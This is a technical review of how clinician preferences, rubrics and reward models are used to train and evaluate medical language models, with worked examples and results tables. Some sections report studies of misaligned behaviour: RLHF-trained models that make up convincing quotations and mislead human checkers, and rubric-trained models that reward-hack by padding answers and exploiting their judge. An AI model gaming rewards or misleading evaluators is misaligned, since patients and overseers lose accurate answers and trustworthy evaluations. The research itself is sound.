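Correcting the text produces a pair in which the edited version normally wins. If a clinician changes "antimitochondrial" to "anti-smooth muscle" in C, the two versions are identical up to that word. A model gives the shared opening the same probability in both, so the opening cancels out of the DPO loss:

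$$h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) = \sum_{t \ge k} h_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \sum_{t \ge k} h_\theta(y_{l,t})$$

Here $k$ is the position of the first changed token, and $h_\theta(y_{w,t})$ is the change, relative to the reference model, in the log-probability of token $t$ given the preceding tokens. Training therefore acts only on the correction and what follows it, not on C's sound reading of the enzymes.

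An edit does not always improve an answer, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, but that by April 2025 the newest models scored higher than the physicians. As models improve, someone may need to check that the edited version is better.

Criteria take longer to write, but a program can then apply them to any number of responses to the same question. However, they rarely suit a different question. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) identifies this poor transfer and the cost of writing new criteria for each case as the main obstacles to training on criteria.

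### The preference pairs behind AMIE

A large developer combined these sources in a later version of AMIE. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on six sets of preference pairs, then used it in reinforcement learning to train the part of AMIE that talks to patients.

| What the pair contains | Pairs | Who or what chose the better response |
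|---|---|---|
| Replies to a patient | 470 | Clinical experts |
| Management of a cardiology case | 1,473 | The expert's response is better by default |
| Management of a breast cancer case | 100 | The expert's response is better by default |
| Replies to a patient | 2,184 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Explanations of an exam answer | 191 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Summaries of health records | 65 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |

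Only 191 of the 4,483 pairs, about 4%, compare medical explanations. Med-PaLM 2, an older Google model, wrote both explanations in each pair, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored them from 1 to 7. No clinician chose between them. Palepu and colleagues also used Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge elsewhere in the project, where it preferred AMIE's management plans to human-written reference plans 75% to 95% of the time. They took this as a sign that model judges favour machine-written text. That bias cannot determine which explanation scores higher, since both are machine-written, but other biases in the model's scoring still can.

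The paper lists the cardiology and breast cancer pairs as human preferences, but "better by default", taken literally, means that the label records who wrote the response. The cardiology pairs seem to come from the same line of work as the study by O'Sullivan and colleagues, in which blinded specialists often preferred AMIE's assessment to a general cardiologist's. If the experts in the pairs were general cardiologists, a specialist would probably have disagreed with many of the default labels. One could still defend the default as safer, because the cardiologists made fewer serious errors.

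The experts wrote shorter and more specific answers than AMIE, so Palepu and colleagues sensibly had AMIE's answers rewritten in the experts' style. Otherwise the reward model could have learned to score short answers higher.

That leaves 470 pairs in which clinicians chose between two responses, all of them replies in a conversation. AMIE later performed at least as well as 21 primary care physicians at managing simulated patients over several visits. This result provides little evidence about the preference labels, because a separate part of the system, which the team did not train on these pairs, wrote the management plans.

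### How far physicians agree on written criteria

The largest public body of physicians' judgements on health answers comes from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped define and write its criteria and check the model that applies them. Some of the test's conversations are machine-generated, and the rest come from people trying to make models fail. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points. For the liver question, a physician might award 7 points for noticing that the ALP is normal and subtract 8 for recommending treatment for the wrong disease.

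A stricter part of the test contains 3,671 conversations and draws on 34 shared criteria, such as whether a response refers an emergency to urgent care. AiNews reports that a criterion counts in this part only if a majority of several physicians agreed that it suited the conversation.

Physicians can agree that a criterion is appropriate and still disagree about whether a response meets it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one response checked against one criterion, usually by two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

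Much of the 77.5% agreement could be due to chance, because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two people who each said "met" 77% of the time at random would agree in about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa is therefore a little under 0.4, well below the 0.69 for physicians in *MedPRMBench*. Physicians relabelling responses for ClinAlign, a 2026 training method, reached 0.47.

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to grade responses and compared it with the physicians by macro F1, which gives equal weight to both verdicts:

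$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro } F1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F1_{\text{met}} + F1_{\text{not met}}\right)$$

For each verdict $c$, $TP_c$ counts the cases where the grader correctly gave it, $FP_c$ those where it gave it wrongly, and $FN_c$ those where it should have given it but didn't. A grader that called everything "met" would be right 77% of the time but score only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health answers, repeated the check on 3,000 sampled cases and got 0.707. Physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. HealthBench states in its summary that physicians agree with each other and with the model 55% to 75% of the time. That range presumably also comes from this kind of balanced measure.

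GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with a physician about as often as another physician would, but it could still make different mistakes. *CLExEval* tested four model judges on 142 outputs that physicians had scored at 0.25 or below. All four were given the correct diagnosis, yet GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of the outputs and a specialised medical model passed every one that it validly scored. These judges were small or older models that had to score a whole explanation, whereas a HealthBench grader judges one criterion at a time. That narrower task probably explains much of the difference.

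The standard a model grader must meet also depends on how much the human graders differ. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares its grader with the majority vote of three senior physicians. The grader can pass by matching the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, so the test gets easier as the weakest physician departs further from the majority.

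### What a disagreement means

Suppose two physicians agree on 78% of cases. Every case might have a right verdict that each physician independently finds 87% of the time, so that they agree on $0.87^2 + 0.13^2$, or about 77%, of cases. A majority vote of three physicians would then raise accuracy to about 95%. Alternatively, physicians might always agree on 56% of cases and be evenly split on the other 44%. Two physicians would agree on half of those by chance, which gives 78% overall, and a majority vote would hide a real division of opinion.

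The liver responses could produce either kind of disagreement. A physician who misses B's error about the ALP has made a mistake. A liver specialist who ranks C above B and a laboratory doctor who does the opposite may both be right for their own purposes. The instructions could also cause disagreement. Many laboratories set the upper limit for ALP below the 260 used in this question, so a physician who does not see that limit could reasonably accept B's claim that 200 is high.

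Borgohain and Mariathas looked for each of these causes in HealthBench. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so habitually strict or lenient physicians were not the problem. Physicians also did not agree more when they graded cases in their own specialty, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded. It does not rule out a difference like the one between the liver specialist and the laboratory doctor.

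Physicians had separately marked whether each conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, and whether medical knowledge itself was uncertain. Missing information made the clearest difference.

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to disagreement. Perhaps physicians who know that a question has no settled answer can still agree on whether a response makes that clear. More complete questions should prevent some disagreements, but the categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

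Some of the remainder may be slips that the same physician would not repeat. HealthBench can't be used to check this because no physician graded the same case twice. Outside medicine, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that many raters have no settled preference and make one up when asked. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Showing clinicians a few pairs twice would measure their consistency with little extra work.

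How a developer stores disagreement also affects training. If 60 of 100 physicians prefer C to B and training uses all their votes, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\beta\,[h_\theta(C) - h_\theta(B)] = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

so the model learns a mild preference. If the developer keeps only the majority verdict, the loss goes on falling as the gap grows, and the model trains on a 60–40 split as if it were unanimous.

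### The infertility study

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, compared automatic scores with clinicians' judgements of the same models. They used 8,201 records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. From details such as a patient's age, hormone levels, ultrasound findings and medical history, a model had to give:

- the type of infertility and an initial diagnosis
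- a treatment, such as IVF, which fertilises eggs in a laboratory, or ICSI, which injects a single sperm into an egg
- a regimen of drugs to stimulate the ovaries, and a starting dose
- its reasoning for these decisions

The team started with an 8-billion-parameter medical model and tried four methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the recorded decisions along with reasoning for them. Having physicians write thousands of explanations would have cost too much, so a language model wrote the reasoning, guided by six examples that two physicians prepared. The other three methods started from this fine-tuned model.

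For DPO, the response based on the hospital record was always preferred to the supervised model's own response. The 1,678 cases included 300 in which the supervised model had already chosen the recorded treatment and regimen, so some rejected responses had little wrong with them. For GRPO, the reward was a weighted sum of four answers:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{treatment}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{regimen}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}$$

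A dose within 25 units of the recorded one earned full credit, and one within 50 units earned half. A response that got the type and treatment right, the regimen wrong and the dose off by 40 units would score 0.6, regardless of its reasoning. The fourth method only added treatment guidelines to the prompt, without further training.

| Method | Average accuracy | Treatment | Regimen | At least one correct initial diagnosis |
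|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.69% | 73.81% | 63.70% | 87.45% |
| Guidelines in the prompt | 75.01% | 74.76% | 59.44% | 87.21% |
| DPO | 76.04% | 75.03% | 60.90% | 41.29% |
| GRPO | 77.14% | 76.49% | 62.36% | 89.40% |

(The average covers infertility type, treatment and regimen.)

GRPO had the highest average, but it led the supervised model by less than half a point. On about 820 test records, it produced roughly 22 more correct treatments but 11 fewer correct regimens than the supervised model, and its doses were slightly further from the recorded ones. Liu and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance. DPO's diagnoses became much worse, which they attribute to long explanations diluting the preference signal.

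Physicians with experience in reproductive medicine then reviewed 100 cases without knowing the source of each response. They scored the responses from the supervised and GRPO models and chose the best among those two and a third based on the original physician's plan.

| | Supervised | GRPO | Original physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best | 51.2% | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Diagnostic accuracy (out of 5) | 4.04 | 3.99 | – |
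| Reasoning (out of 5) | 4.17 | 4.08 | – |
| Feasibility of treatment (out of 5) | 4.21 | 4.09 | – |
| Irrelevant or fabricated content | 18.6% | 15.0% | – |

The physicians chose the supervised model about twice as often as GRPO, although the scores are very close. On a five-point scale, the supervised model leads by 0.09 points for reasoning and 0.12 for feasibility (Cohen's d = 0.22 and 0.25). If the differences are normally distributed, it scored higher in about 59% and 60% of cases, respectively. Both results are only just significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.048 and 0.045). A choice records which response a physician preferred, but not by how much, so a small but fairly consistent advantage can produce a large difference in how often each model is chosen.

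The contrast with the automatic scores, which Liu and colleagues call an "alignment paradox", is less paradoxical given what those scores measure. A model gets a point for matching the plan in the hospital record, and the physicians chose that plan least often. Liu and colleagues note that several regimens can suit the same patient. A model could therefore be marked wrong for recommending a regimen that the reviewers would have accepted.

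The 22.7% also doesn't strictly compare doctors with models, because a language model may have written the explanation in the third response too. The paper describes that response both as the original plan and as a response generated from it.

### Better reasoning or clearer prose?

Liu and colleagues think the supervised model reasoned better. GRPO rewarded only four answers, so its explanations could drift away from those the supervised model had learned to imitate. The physicians also rated the supervised model's treatment plans as more feasible, which is a judgement about what would happen to the patient, not just about the writing. This fits other evidence that rewarding only answers can damage explanations.

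But the physicians may have been rewarding explanations that were easier to read. They saw no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy, and they found more irrelevant or fabricated content in the output of the model they preferred, though the paper reports no significance test for this second difference. If they had chosen based on sound reasoning, the preferred model would probably have produced less of this content. The supervised model had also been trained to imitate a language model's explanations, which tend to be fluent and well organised.

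When clinicians in *MedArena* gave a reason for their choice, about a third mentioned depth and detail and only about a fifth mentioned accuracy. The preferred responses were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. Yet when Wu and colleagues adjusted for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations, the ranking of the twelve models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.96). Surface style alone does not seem to explain clinicians' preferences, but the adjustment does not show whether the extra text in longer responses was useful medical content or padding.

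The infertility study does not show whether physicians preferred the supervised model's explanations for their reasoning or their clarity, because it did not score the two separately. A follow-up could rewrite both models' explanations in the same style, as the AMIE study did with its cardiology answers, and ask the physicians to compare them again. If they still preferred the supervised model, better reasoning would be the more likely explanation. For now, the other model's lower rate of fabrication seems a good reason not to treat the supervised model as safer.

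The study also does not show what happens when a model trains on clinicians' preferences, because it used the clinicians' choices only as a test. All the training labels came from hospital records and a language model.

### When training on approval makes errors more convincing

If clinicians do reward clear prose, training on their choices could teach a model to sound right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this idea outside medicine, using questions about long stories and programming problems. For the stories, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with two reward models that predicted people's approval. For programming, they imitated a hurried human checker by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

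People then judged whether the answers were right, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Training made them approve more answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. These are the shares of wrong answers that people accepted:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
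| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model made up more convincing quotations and defended wrong answers more consistently. A model rewarded directly for matching an answer key misled people far less often.

A later re-examination weakens this evidence considerably. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), on the research site ICLR Blogposts, found that the reward models were not given the stories. The model in training received only a short opening passage, which was too little to answer about 87% of the questions. Because it could not learn to answer them correctly, it could earn more reward only by making its answers sound correct. A repeat of the experiment used the general reward model, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer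 increased at the expense of correctness.

They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not ask people to judge the new answers. The original problem disappeared even when they cut the stories short again, so some of the change came from the newer model. With the shortened stories, though, accuracy stayed close to chance. They still accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. But they think much of the original result may come from the faulty set-up, and that it provides little evidence about whether, or how much, ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people.

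*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports results consistent with the original study. RLHF raised the share of responses with the top rating to more than 80%. In a product recommendation test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

Clinicians with enough time and the right sources may be harder to fool than people with three minutes and an unfamiliar story, and some evidence supports this. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), lay readers rated three models' medical explanations about equally good, while physicians distinguished between them more. The physicians in *CLExEval* gave low marks for diagnosis to explanations they found very well written. The corrected story experiment suggests that sources matter too, although in that experiment the reward model, not a person, gained access to the full text.

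None of these studies trained a model on clinicians' approval and then checked whether clinicians missed its remaining errors. A direct test would be to train one model on clinicians' quick choices and another on choices they made with the patient's record, laboratory limits and guidelines open. B, for example, would be much easier to catch with the ALP limit of 260 on the screen. Other clinicians could then look for errors in both models' explanations.

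## Turning clinician judgement into reusable rubrics and reward models

Once a clinician has written a criterion for the liver question, such as "recognises that an ALP of 200 is normal", a model judge can check later explanations against it, so the clinician does not have to read every one. The judge's verdicts can then serve as a reward in training.

The usual way to turn a rubric into a reward is a weighted sum:

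$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that response $y$ meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. GRPO can use the resulting score in place of the 1 or 0 from an answer key. With one criterion for the antibodies and another for the ALP, A now scores higher than B.

A broader criterion, such as "interprets test results correctly", would suit thousands of questions but would require the judge to supply more medical knowledge, in this case that 200 is below the limit.

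### From physicians' choices to criteria

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, a method released in February 2026, started with physicians' choices and turned them into criteria:

1. They collected 103,575 questions with paired responses, mostly labelled by ordinary users. GPT-5.1 picked out 7,034 medical ones.
2. Three physicians independently chose the better response in each pair, and the majority's choice became the label.
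3. GPT-5.1 read the question, both responses and the physicians' choice, and drafted 7 to 20 checkable criteria.
4. One physician suggested corrections to the draft and another audited them. If the two did not agree, the rubric went through another round.

All three physicians made the same choice for 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, giving a kappa of 0.47. Two physicians picked at random agreed about 70% of the time. The physicians agreed with the original users 60% to 64% of the time, so relabelling changed the data. But GPT-5.1 received only the majority's choice, so it would have drafted equally firm criteria for split and unanimous votes.

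About three quarters of the rubrics passed after one round and none needed more than three, though the 111 physicians spent about 632 hours on the project. To avoid repeating this work for every new question, Lyu and colleagues condensed the criteria into 119 reusable principles. They worked with physicians to define categories for a question's urgency, how much information is missing, whether the person asking is a professional, and the type of task. The physicians added a task category for advice before and after operations, which patients often ask about but the model's own groupings had largely omitted.

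GPT-5.1 sorted the rubrics into these categories. A program grouped similar criteria, GPT-5.1 condensed each group into a sentence, and physicians edited the resulting principles. One principle covers questions that nobody can settle without examining the patient. The response should state that limit, avoid a definite diagnosis and suggest a low-risk way to find out more.

For a new question, GPT-5.1 chooses the categories, looks up the matching principles (about 23 on average) and rewrites them as criteria for that question. No physician sees the question or the criteria. If a criterion includes the fact that an ALP of 200 is normal, GPT-5.1 supplied that fact.

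### What the physicians' edits added

Lyu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on each kind of criteria. HealthBench-Hard contains 1,000 of HealthBench's most difficult conversations. The last two columns come from LLMEval-Med, a separate test based on health records and expert-written scenarios.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench-Hard | Full HealthBench | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
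|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Drafts by GPT-5.1 | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Criteria from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Criteria from principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

On HealthBench-Hard, the model gained 16.0 points with the drafts alone and 17.7 with physician-revised criteria. On medical reasoning, the drafts added nothing, while the revision added 6.9 points. The principles kept less than half of that gain, perhaps because reasoning mistakes are often specific to the case. On safety, the model did better when trained on unrevised drafts than on revised criteria.

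The paper reports no repeat runs or margins of error, so the smaller gaps are hard to interpret. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of the same kind of training, provides a rough comparison. Its researchers repeated the training of a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family three times, and the HealthBench scores varied by two to three points. The differences of 1.7 and 1.5 points between drafts, revised criteria and principles could easily be chance. The 6.9 points on medical reasoning are harder to attribute to chance, but Lyu and colleagues report that gains on multi-step reasoning were not consistently significant. They think their method mainly improves helpfulness and safety.

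All the trained models relied on expert input, so they don't show what happens without it. Even for the drafts, GPT-5.1 was told which response the physicians preferred, and the principles came from criteria that physicians had revised. Training on drafts based on the users' original labels, or on no labels, would show how much the physicians' choices helped.

In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues kept computation fixed and varied the number of different questions from 1,000 to 20,000. Scores on HealthBench-Hard kept rising as questions were added, with the largest gains up to 5,000 questions. Decent criteria for many questions may therefore be more useful than excellent criteria for a few. However, their main training runs usually stopped improving within 20 updates, which is a little puzzling. At the stated batch size of 64, that would be 1,280 questions, less than a fifth of the original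 7,034.

The judge adds its own errors. During training, a 32-billion-parameter model checked the criteria, and on 87.6% of 11,446 checks its verdicts matched those of GPT-4.1, which is itself an imperfect substitute for a physician.

### General criteria and reference answers

Health-SCORE, from Yang and colleagues at Optum AI, uses just 29 criteria. The team started with the physician-written criteria for HealthBench's health data tasks, such as writing up a patient's notes, and grouped those with similar meanings. Domain experts then corrected the groups and helped write one general criterion for each. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.9). One of the 29 criteria is that the response doesn't invent clinical information, and another is that it gives the correct differential diagnoses.

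For each question, a model rates the relevance of every criterion from 1 to 5, and the program keeps the relevant ones, 11.5 on average. With this selection, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.345 out of 1 on the held-out conversations, compared with 0.051 when all 29 criteria were applied to every question. Some of the criteria help explain the difference, because they would make an answer to the liver question worse. One requires a combination of treatments, another requires the headings of a standard clinical note, and a third requires a call for urgent action.

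The same model scored 0.321 when GPT-4.1 wrote new criteria for each question, and 0.278 when the only criterion was a single general instruction. Yang and colleagues describe Health-SCORE as competitive with HealthBench's own physician-written criteria, but they show this comparison only in a chart.

The lead over model-written criteria is small, and Health-SCORE may have had an advantage because its 29 criteria seem to summarise the whole collection, including the conversations used for testing. The experts checked 500 assignments, 10% of the total, so there were about 5,000. That matches the number of criteria in the whole collection, which has 477 conversations with about 10.5 criteria each. However, Health-SCORE also beat the simpler rewards on CSEDB, a Chinese medical test with differently organised criteria, where this advantage would not have helped.

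Experts can also supply good reference answers and let a model derive the criteria from them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with physician-written criteria by training 7-billion-parameter models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and testing them on 1,000 others. Practitioners had approved the reference answers.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
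| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a score after seeing the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria based on the reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria the model wrote with a reference answer did about as well as the physicians' own, while criteria it wrote without one did 3.9 points worse. This suggests that the experts' knowledge of what a good answer contains mattered more than their help with writing criteria.

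Imitating expert answers gave the worst result in the table. It also teaches a model the style of those answers, whereas an answer in any style can meet a criterion such as "reads the ALP as normal".

Gunjal and colleagues also found that one fixed list of general criteria for all questions did worse than criteria written for each question. This agrees with the result for Health-SCORE without selection. General criteria seem to work only when a model first selects the ones relevant to the question or, as in ClinAlign, adapts them to it.

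### A reward model trained from psychiatry papers

With a general rubric and enough scored examples, a developer can train a reward model to do the grading. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this for psychiatry in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*. Five psychiatrists defined a rubric with seven parts. Five parts cover clinical content (the cause of the disorder, symptoms, examination findings, alternative diagnoses and treatment) and earn 0 or 2 points each. The other two, clarity and organisation, earn −1 or +1 each.

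The weights favour clinical content over style. A response with perfect clinical content scores 8 even if it is unclear and badly organised, while a clear, orderly response that gets all the clinical content wrong scores 2. Even so, making an unclear response clear adds two points, as much as correcting one kind of clinical error.

GPT-5 wrote questions and answers based on 4,474 psychiatry papers. It also wrote versions of the answers aimed at particular parts of the rubric, so the psychiatrists did not have to score thousands of responses. The reward model, ClinRM, is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 18,569 scored examples. Clinical experts checked about a tenth of the examples and found 83.1% of those acceptable.

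Lin and colleagues used ClinRM's scores as the reward in GRPO, a combination they call ClinMPO, and compared it with GRPO that used an answer key for the reward. They tested both on 1,737 questions that at least five of 13 models had not answered correctly.

| Model size | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Answer-only GRPO | ClinMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 24.8% | 28.1% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
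| 8 billion parameters | 28.3% | 30.7% | 31.0% | 32.4% |

ClinMPO's lead over answer-only training is 31 questions for the smaller model and 23 for the larger one. The paper gives significance tests only for the comparisons with the original models. There was almost no correlation between the questions that the original model answered correctly and those that the ClinMPO model did. Lin and colleagues see this as a sign that training reorganised the model's responses, but a large amount of guessing would produce the same pattern, and scores close to 30% are consistent with that.

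Three clinicians then compared explanations from the original 8-billion-parameter model and the ClinMPO model for 521 questions, without knowing which was which. Clinical errors decreased in 48.9% of cases and increased in 22.3%, while clarity improved in 63.9%. This is good evidence that the explanations improved, but not that ClinRM caused the improvement. The ClinMPO model had first undergone supervised fine-tuning on questions with written explanations, and the clinicians did not assess the model at that stage or after answer-only GRPO.

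On average, explanations also became clearer and better organised in the cases where the original model had been right and the ClinMPO model was wrong, and these explanations are the most likely to mislead a hurried reader.

### How well the reward model agrees with clinicians

Lin and colleagues used the same 521 pairs to test ClinRM. When ClinRM and the majority of clinicians each preferred one response, they chose the same one 71.7% of the time for clinical accuracy, 100% for clarity and 97.2% for organisation. These figures exclude the many pairs that either side scored as a tie. The first and last columns below are calculated from the shares of responses that the clinicians rated better or worse after training.

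| Part of the rubric | Pairs where clinicians' average scores differed | Pairs where both sides had a preference | Same preference | Agreement from always choosing the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 371 | 205 | 147 (71.7%) | 69% |
| Clarity | about 346 | 152 | 152 (100%) | 96% |
| Organisation | 244 | 72 | 70 (97.2%) | 95% |

Leaving out ties makes sense for measuring how often ClinRM picks the wrong response, but it hides the differences that ClinRM does not detect. The clinicians' average scores differed in about 346 pairs, but the clinicians and ClinRM both had a preference in only 152. The gap is partly an artefact, since the averages can differ when only one of the three clinicians saw a difference. Still, ClinRM probably gave equal scores to many pairs that clinicians could tell apart, and training on those scores cannot teach the model which response is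 better.

The last column suggests a more serious problem. Every pair consisted of one response from the original model and one from a model trained to score well with ClinRM, and clinicians usually preferred the second. A rule that always chose the trained model would have agreed with them almost as often as ClinRM did. On clinical accuracy, the rule would have agreed 69% of the time and ClinRM agreed 71.7% of the time, although the comparison is approximate because the rule covers more pairs. Comparing responses from the same model would be a much better test, and it is also what GRPO does.

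### Scoring more points with worse answers

A model trained on a rubric may learn to meet the criteria without answering the question well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, released in September 2026, measured this using two sets of HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, the kind of score developers usually report. "Appropriateness" is the score on the shared physician-consensus criteria, which the models did not train on.

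The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions that typically had 20 to 30 criteria, using their weighted sum as the reward. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Responses grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation, one of which was not to bury an emergency referral in a long response.

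The weights help explain this. One training question, about possible causes of neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. A response earns 10 points for listing urgent warning signs, 8 for stating that the pain began after the accident (which the user had just written) and 7 for mentioning whiplash or muscle strain. A response that omits the warning signs can more than make up the 10 lost points with two easy sentences that meet the other two criteria.

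The researchers also tested the reward before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical questions. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Removing the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning.

Some of the exploitation involved the judge as well as the criteria. Two models checked the trained model's responses against the physicians' criteria, one from the same family as the training judge and the other, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another company. The first accepted about 45% of these criteria as met when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not, up from 27.5% before training. A developer who tests a model with a judge from the same family as its training judge could therefore miss much of the exploitation.

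The size of the fall is uncertain for the same reason. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 8 with the related judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with each other (an average balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). But when the researchers showed two judges the answers without any rubric, both preferred the original model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they reached a consistent decision. No clinicians compared the answers.

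This problem may also affect Lyu and colleagues' result, because their main evidence is a higher score on HealthBench's detailed criteria. However, their model also improved on a separate safety test, and their short training runs may have limited the problem. In the September study, most of the decline in appropriateness had happened by the 50th update.

Training with Health-SCORE shortened final answers to an average of 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model and 425 after training on physician-written criteria. One of Health-SCORE's 29 criteria penalises long or redundant responses. Yang and colleagues caution that a model could still take other shortcuts, such as using stock phrases or adding too many disclaimers.

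### Making the criteria count together

The repair proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, sorts a question's criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets everything in it. For ordinary positive criteria, the reward becomes

$$R_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} s_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where $G_k$ is a group of criteria and $W_k$ is the sum of their weights. The product is 1 if every criterion in the group is met and 0 if any one fails. In practice, a model rewrites each group as a short description and the judge gives one verdict on it. Each description also names something that makes the group fail outright. For the car accident, the 32 criteria become four groups, and the group about recognising an emergency fails if the response presents the situation as non-urgent.

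Suppose a rubric for the liver question gives 3 points each for reading the ALP as normal, diagnosing autoimmune hepatitis and naming the right antibodies. It gives 1 point each for mentioning viral hepatitis, liver biopsy and thyroid disease. The first three criteria form one group and the last three another.

| Response | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 |
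| B, with the three extra topics mentioned | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 |

With the weighted sum, B can double its score and match C's just by mentioning three more topics. Grouping removes B's credit for a lucky answer, but padding still earns points through the second group. Grouping also removes all of C's credit for sound reasoning, so the padded B now scores higher than C. Partial credit within each group would help C. In testing, a version with four levels of credit per group did about as well as the all-or-nothing version.

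These are the main results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs for each method:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with an added criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria in groups, not rewritten | 33.8 | 34.9 |
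| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, with the added criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Shorter responses hardly helped, so length alone was not the problem. Changing how the criteria were combined, but not their wording, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric and is much simpler. Gunjal and colleagues had also got their best results with an overall score.

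The researchers conclude that the weighted sum is the main weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues, in an earlier 2026 study that the researchers discuss, blamed rubrics that omit important ways to fail. The table gives both explanations some support. Adding one criterion about staying on topic and suiting the person asking helped nearly as much as grouping, and combining that criterion with ProRubric helped most. However, the criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness score measures, so part of its benefit may not carry over to other tests.

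Every version in the table still gives less appropriate responses than the untrained model. ProRubric's responses averaged 9,800 characters, over three times the original length, and removing the key advice from an answer lowered its reward by only 2.2 points.

Supervised fine-tuning did better in medicine. The researchers trained the same model to imitate about 26,000 published responses, each the highest-scoring of six on a rubric. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. The rubric was used only to select the examples, so the model could not learn easy ways to score points on it during training. However, the model's score on US licensing exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric's barely fell.

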